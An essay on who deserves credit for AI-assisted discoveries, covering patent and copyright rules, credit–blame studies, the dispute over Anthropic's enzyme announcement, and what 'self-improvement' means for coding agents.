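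Choosing alone can also be an achievement. Marcel Duchamp exhibited ordinary manufactured objects, which he called readymades, and nobody thinks the factories were the artists. In an interview that Dennett quotes, Duchamp said choosing was very difficult because after fifteen days with an object "you begin to like it or to hate it", and he wanted to do neither.

Goals and judgement can also explain why one group succeeds where another fails. If a hundred teams use the same model and only one makes a discovery, the model can't explain why that team succeeded and the others didn't. But this argument depends on what we compare. If one team tries an old model and a new one on the same problem and only the new one succeeds, the difference in results comes from the model.

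Finally, people can answer for the result. OpenAI could explain why it released the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, admit that releasing it was a mistake, and withdraw the model. We name authors largely so that we know who will do these things.

Expressing a wish is not enough to earn credit for a design. A customer who asks a jeweller for a beautiful ring has not designed it, even if she turns down two before accepting the third. Her claim gets stronger as her instructions become more specific and her judgement becomes harder to replace. We could test how replaceable her judgement is by letting other people choose from the same candidates. If their choices turned out as well as hers, her choice took little skill, however much the result depended on it. By this standard, the people who worked out what a test should reward have a much better claim to credit than those who kept whatever scored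 highest.

### What plant patents and the Nobel Prize reward

Long before AI, American law had to decide whether finding a good variant deserves a reward. The Plant Patent Act of 1930 offered a patent to anyone who "invented or discovered" a distinct new variety of plant and reproduced it asexually, for instance by cuttings or grafts. Such varieties often arose from a chance mutation in a single branch, but the congressional committees behind the Act still defended rewarding the growers who found them. They argued that a new variety found in cultivation, unlike a new mineral, may exist as only one plant and will not arise again or multiply in nature without help. On this argument, selectors deserve a reward because they preserve something that would otherwise disappear.

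The wording of the law today is much the same, but noticing a plant and propagating it is not enough. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) cites a 2012 court decision, *In re Beineke*, on this point. The inventor must have helped to create the plant, through breeding or other agricultural or horticultural work, and must also have recognized that it was unique and reproduced it asexually. Walter Beineke had found and propagated two unusually good white oaks, and the court ruled against him. Plant patents are therefore granted for something close to Darwin's methodical selection, in which the breeder helps to bring the variety about, and not for finding a finished variety.

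The 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry rewarded three people for inventing ways of selecting molecules, not for designing a molecule change by change. Half went to Arnold for the directed evolution of enzymes. George Smith and Gregory Winter shared the other half for phage display, in which a virus carries a protein on its surface and the gene for that protein inside. A researcher who picks out the proteins that stick to a target therefore also gets their genes.

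The prize shows that chemists admire the skill of setting up such a process, but not that the selectors contributed more than the mutations did, because mutation could not have won it. Everyday language is less strict about who can win. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* mentions in passing that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, "won" the 2024 chemistry prize. The committee gave half of that prize to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold.

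### US rules on AI inventions and AI outputs

Under the patent office's guidance, which took effect in November 2025, only a natural person can be an inventor, and the standard for inventorship is the same whether or not anyone used AI. The test is conception, which requires an inventor to have had "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand", rather than a general goal or research plan. The idea must be clear enough that a person of ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research or experiment. To be joint inventors, people who worked with an AI system must each have contributed significantly to the invention and done more than explain what was already known. The office classes AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment, and accepts that they may "generate ideas".

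Suppose a person gives an AI system a goal, and the system returns a finished design that works. The goal is not a conception, and the system can't be the inventor, so the invention may have no inventor. The person might argue that she conceived the invention when she read and understood the design. US courts have accepted something similar in chemistry and biology, where an inventor sometimes has no definite idea of a molecule until an experiment has produced it. The guidance doesn't settle whether reading an AI system's output is enough. But under the office's earlier guidance, from February 2024, a person who merely recognised and appreciated an AI output as an invention was not necessarily an inventor.

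The USPTO withdrew all of its 2024 inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions. *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)* (Garg and Chagoya Cortés, 2026) still treated the replacement as current in March 2026. The new guidance is for the office's examiners, so a court could read the same precedents differently.

Copyright law deals more directly with people who choose among outputs. The second part of the US Copyright Office's report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, concluded that copyright covers a person's own expression that is still perceptible in an AI output, a person's creative changes to the output, and the creative selection or arrangement of AI material within a larger work. It does not cover material that AI generated without enough human control over the expression. The Office thought that prompts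 alone do not give that control with generally available technology. Revising a prompt many times and keeping the best result does not help, because the user has accepted the system's version rather than written it.

The Office had already applied this view in 2023, when it refused to register the artist Jason Allen's picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* because he would not give up his claim to the parts that AI had generated. Allen said that he had entered at least 624 prompts in Midjourney to get the picture. Someone who arranged twenty such pictures into a book could own the copyright in the arrangement. The Office uses the 2025 report to explain its view of existing law and guide its registration decisions, but courts do not have to follow the report.

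A gardener who breeds a rose by choosing among seedlings can patent it, but an artist who chooses among hundreds of AI pictures owns no copyright in the one she keeps. These rules serve different purposes, and neither measures how much credit someone deserves. Patents exist to encourage invention and to establish who can license an invention or sue over it. According to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Issues New AI Inventorship Guidance, Snubs Vidal’s Approach* (2025), the new guidance implements an executive order meant to promote American leadership in AI. Rich and Borella (2025) point out that both versions of the guidance rest on the same court decisions, and that the difference was a new administration. Replacing the guidance did not change how much anyone had contributed to an invention.

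More fundamentally, the patent rule can't settle the moral question because it excludes AI systems for not being persons, no matter how sophisticated they are or what they contributed. The rule can also differ between countries. In 2021 South Africa granted a patent that named an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor, and a US court turned down the same applicant the following year.

### How people assign credit and blame

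In *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argued that people who use AI to produce something good may deserve less credit than if they had made it unaided, but can still deserve full blame if the result is harmful. This asymmetry is reasonable if praise and blame have different conditions. A journalist who publishes an AI system's false claim without checking it is at fault because checking was her job, but she would have shown no skill even if the claim had been true.

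The same group, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, then tested public opinion in *Credit and blame for AI-generated content* (2024), an experiment with about 1,800 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants judged someone who had produced a helpful or harmful text without AI, with a standard language model, or with a model trained further on that person's own earlier writing. They generally gave the user more credit for a helpful text produced with the personalised model than with the standard one. For harmful texts, the kind of model made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception among the Chinese participants. British participants blamed users of either model more than people who had used no AI.

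The result on credit suggests people think that if a model writes well because it learned from someone's earlier work, that person deserves part of the praise. The experiment is weaker evidence about selection, because its users were not choosing from a large batch of drafts. A follow-up could keep the final text the same and vary how many drafts the user had rejected and how much expertise that took. Even a clear result would only show who people believe deserves credit, and they could be wrong.

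### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme

In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026), Anthropic announced that its model had "autonomously discovered" the system, with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, and its DNA contains a distinctive series of repeats. The new system also has a series of repeats, next to the gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The system occurs mainly in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic called such enzymes array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ARTs.

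Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. They had regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three of those years, and Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished manuscript with Claude. The table lists who did what, according to the people involved.

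| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Find the enzymes in jumbo phages, a group of unusually large viruses, in 2022 | Mestre |
| Connect the repeats with the enzymes, over a year before the announcement, without publishing it | Mestre and colleagues |
| Choose reverse transcriptases as the target and supply five examples | Anthropic's scientists |
| Write search software, go through more than 200,000 of these enzymes and reduce them to 20 | About 950 Claude agents, in 21 hours |
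| Notice the repeats, compare them with CRISPR and search the literature | One of the agents |
| Review the agent's report and test the system in the laboratory | Anthropic's scientists |

*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes how the agents narrowed the search and reports that laboratory tests found that the repeats produce a series of distinct short RNAs. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and the work had not been peer reviewed when Anthropic announced it. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claimed only to have recognised the pattern beside it. Mestre says his group had also found that pattern.

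The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), first published by The New York Times, reports that Mestre worried Anthropic had used his unpublished work to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its molecular biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Reporters saw messages and figures that seemed to show Claude's extensive involvement in Mestre's research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said he and others had been talking with Mestre about these systems for years. Mestre was struck that Claude had used the same public data from a 2022 experiment as his own group, but he accepted that coincidences happen in a field where everyone does more or less the same things.

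Mestre told CNN, in the article that Scripps News carried, that he couldn't show that Anthropic had deliberately taken anything. He said information about his work might have reached the model in training, but he had come to think it more likely that prior knowledge and human direction had played a larger part than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

If Mestre's findings were in the training data, Claude was closer to the Spakesheare that had the play in its memory, and part of the causal credit for Anthropic's result belongs to Mestre's group in Copenhagen. If they were not, the group contributed nothing to that result but still found the system first, and Claude made an independent rediscovery, which can show as much skill as a first discovery. If the scientists steered the search closely, the agents did real work, but "autonomously" was the wrong word for it.

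There is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. The company's denial, if accurate, rules out only one way this could have happened. In 2023, ReNegade Therapeutics, a company Mestre had advised, filed a patent covering these enzymes, and patent filings normally become public after 18 months. A model could have learned about the enzymes from the filing without anyone reading a private conversation. But the filing could explain the repeats only if it described them.

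Anthropic's scientists did not publish their exact prompts, which would show how much direction they gave. To test whether Mestre's drafts were necessary, Anthropic could repeat the search with a model trained before he uploaded them. If that model also noticed the repeats, the drafts were not necessary. A failure would be harder to interpret, because older models are also less capable.

Outside scientists disagreed about how much the direction mattered. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought it was a real shift that the agents had started from a broad instruction and had to judge for themselves what was interesting. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists and experts in the field. Both can be right, because the agents and the experts each made important choices. The agents discarded all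 but about one in 10,000 of the enzymes they looked at, so they did most of the selecting as well as the searching. But experts chose a field where such a search might succeed, and then decided that this report was worth months of laboratory work.

Praise for effort is easier to assign. Mestre's group put considerable effort into a rare and difficult system over four years. The agents' 21 hours of work cost Anthropic money, but nobody can say with confidence whether the work was any burden to the agents. Finkelstein's remark that AI is useful where students would get tired or bored suggests that a person would deserve credit for enduring the tedium.

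A second Anthropic project drew similar comments in November. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that researchers used Claude to search 15 billion proteins for relatives of the one that forms vaults, barrel-shaped particles whose function in our cells is unknown. They found candidates in bacteria and in viruses that infect them. The researchers could purify protein from fifteen of the candidates, and seven of those assembled into vault-like particles. The biochemist Edward Marcotte considered the search result unsurprising, because earlier work had pointed to such proteins, and saw the laboratory proof as the advance. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had joined the project as an adviser a month earlier, found it hard to say how much of the merit was Claude's and how much belonged to the company's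 enormous resources. We don't usually credit money with skill, even when it helps produce a result.

### What "self" claims in "self-improvement"

Calling a process "self-improvement" also gives the system credit. The term can mean that a system changes itself, that it designs the change, or that it judges whether the change is good. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents edit their own code, but the language model that writes the edits never changes. The agents do not judge the edits either, since people wrote the test. Even the first meaning is doubtful in the experiment that MiniMax presented as M2.7 helping to develop itself, because M2.7 was improving another model.

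The "self" in "self-improvement" is also imprecise, because it covers both a parent and its child. An agent that writes a better successor usually doesn't change, and the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps both in its archive. The lineage improves, not the individual, as in Sober's point about selection.

On one view, the people who do the selecting deserve credit for the improvement. A breeder doesn't call greyhounds self-improving, and when a program designs its own variants, they are still judged by someone else's standard. The ablation in which scores no longer decided which agents had descendants supports this view, since the gain on SWE-bench fell from 30 points to three. So does the same system's failure on two new tasks until people rewrote its prompt. ELITE is evidence against it, because its model judged its own edits without a benchmark and came within one task of the Darwin Gödel Machine's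 score, although people had still written the instructions for judging.

On the other view, a system improves itself if it designs better successors. An examination board sets the questions and decides who passes, but we still say that a student who prepares for the exam has improved herself, and we don't credit the board with her knowledge. Self-improvement is therefore possible even when the standard comes from outside. The analogy is limited because the software in an AI loop determines which agents have descendants, whereas an examination board doesn't usually decide which version of the student will continue to exist.

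Supporters of this second view need evidence that the improved system is also better at improving agents. Scores can rise even when the same unimproved designer keeps proposing edits and only the best-scoring edits are kept. The right experiment compares early and late agents as designers, with the same test, budget and rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues came close to this, though with unequal budgets. When they had the original agent write every edit, the gain fell from 30 points to 19. If the gain had stayed at 30, the agents would have become better at repairing software without becoming better at improving agents.

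People who hold these two views could agree about every one of these results and still disagree about whether to call the systems "self-improving", because one side cares who decided what "better" means and the other cares who worked out how to achieve it. For current coding agents, the term fairly describes part of the design work but is misleading about the standard used to judge the designs. To support the claim that a system improves itself in the full sense, someone would have to show that its later versions also set better goals, and people would need a standard of their own to recognise those goals as better.
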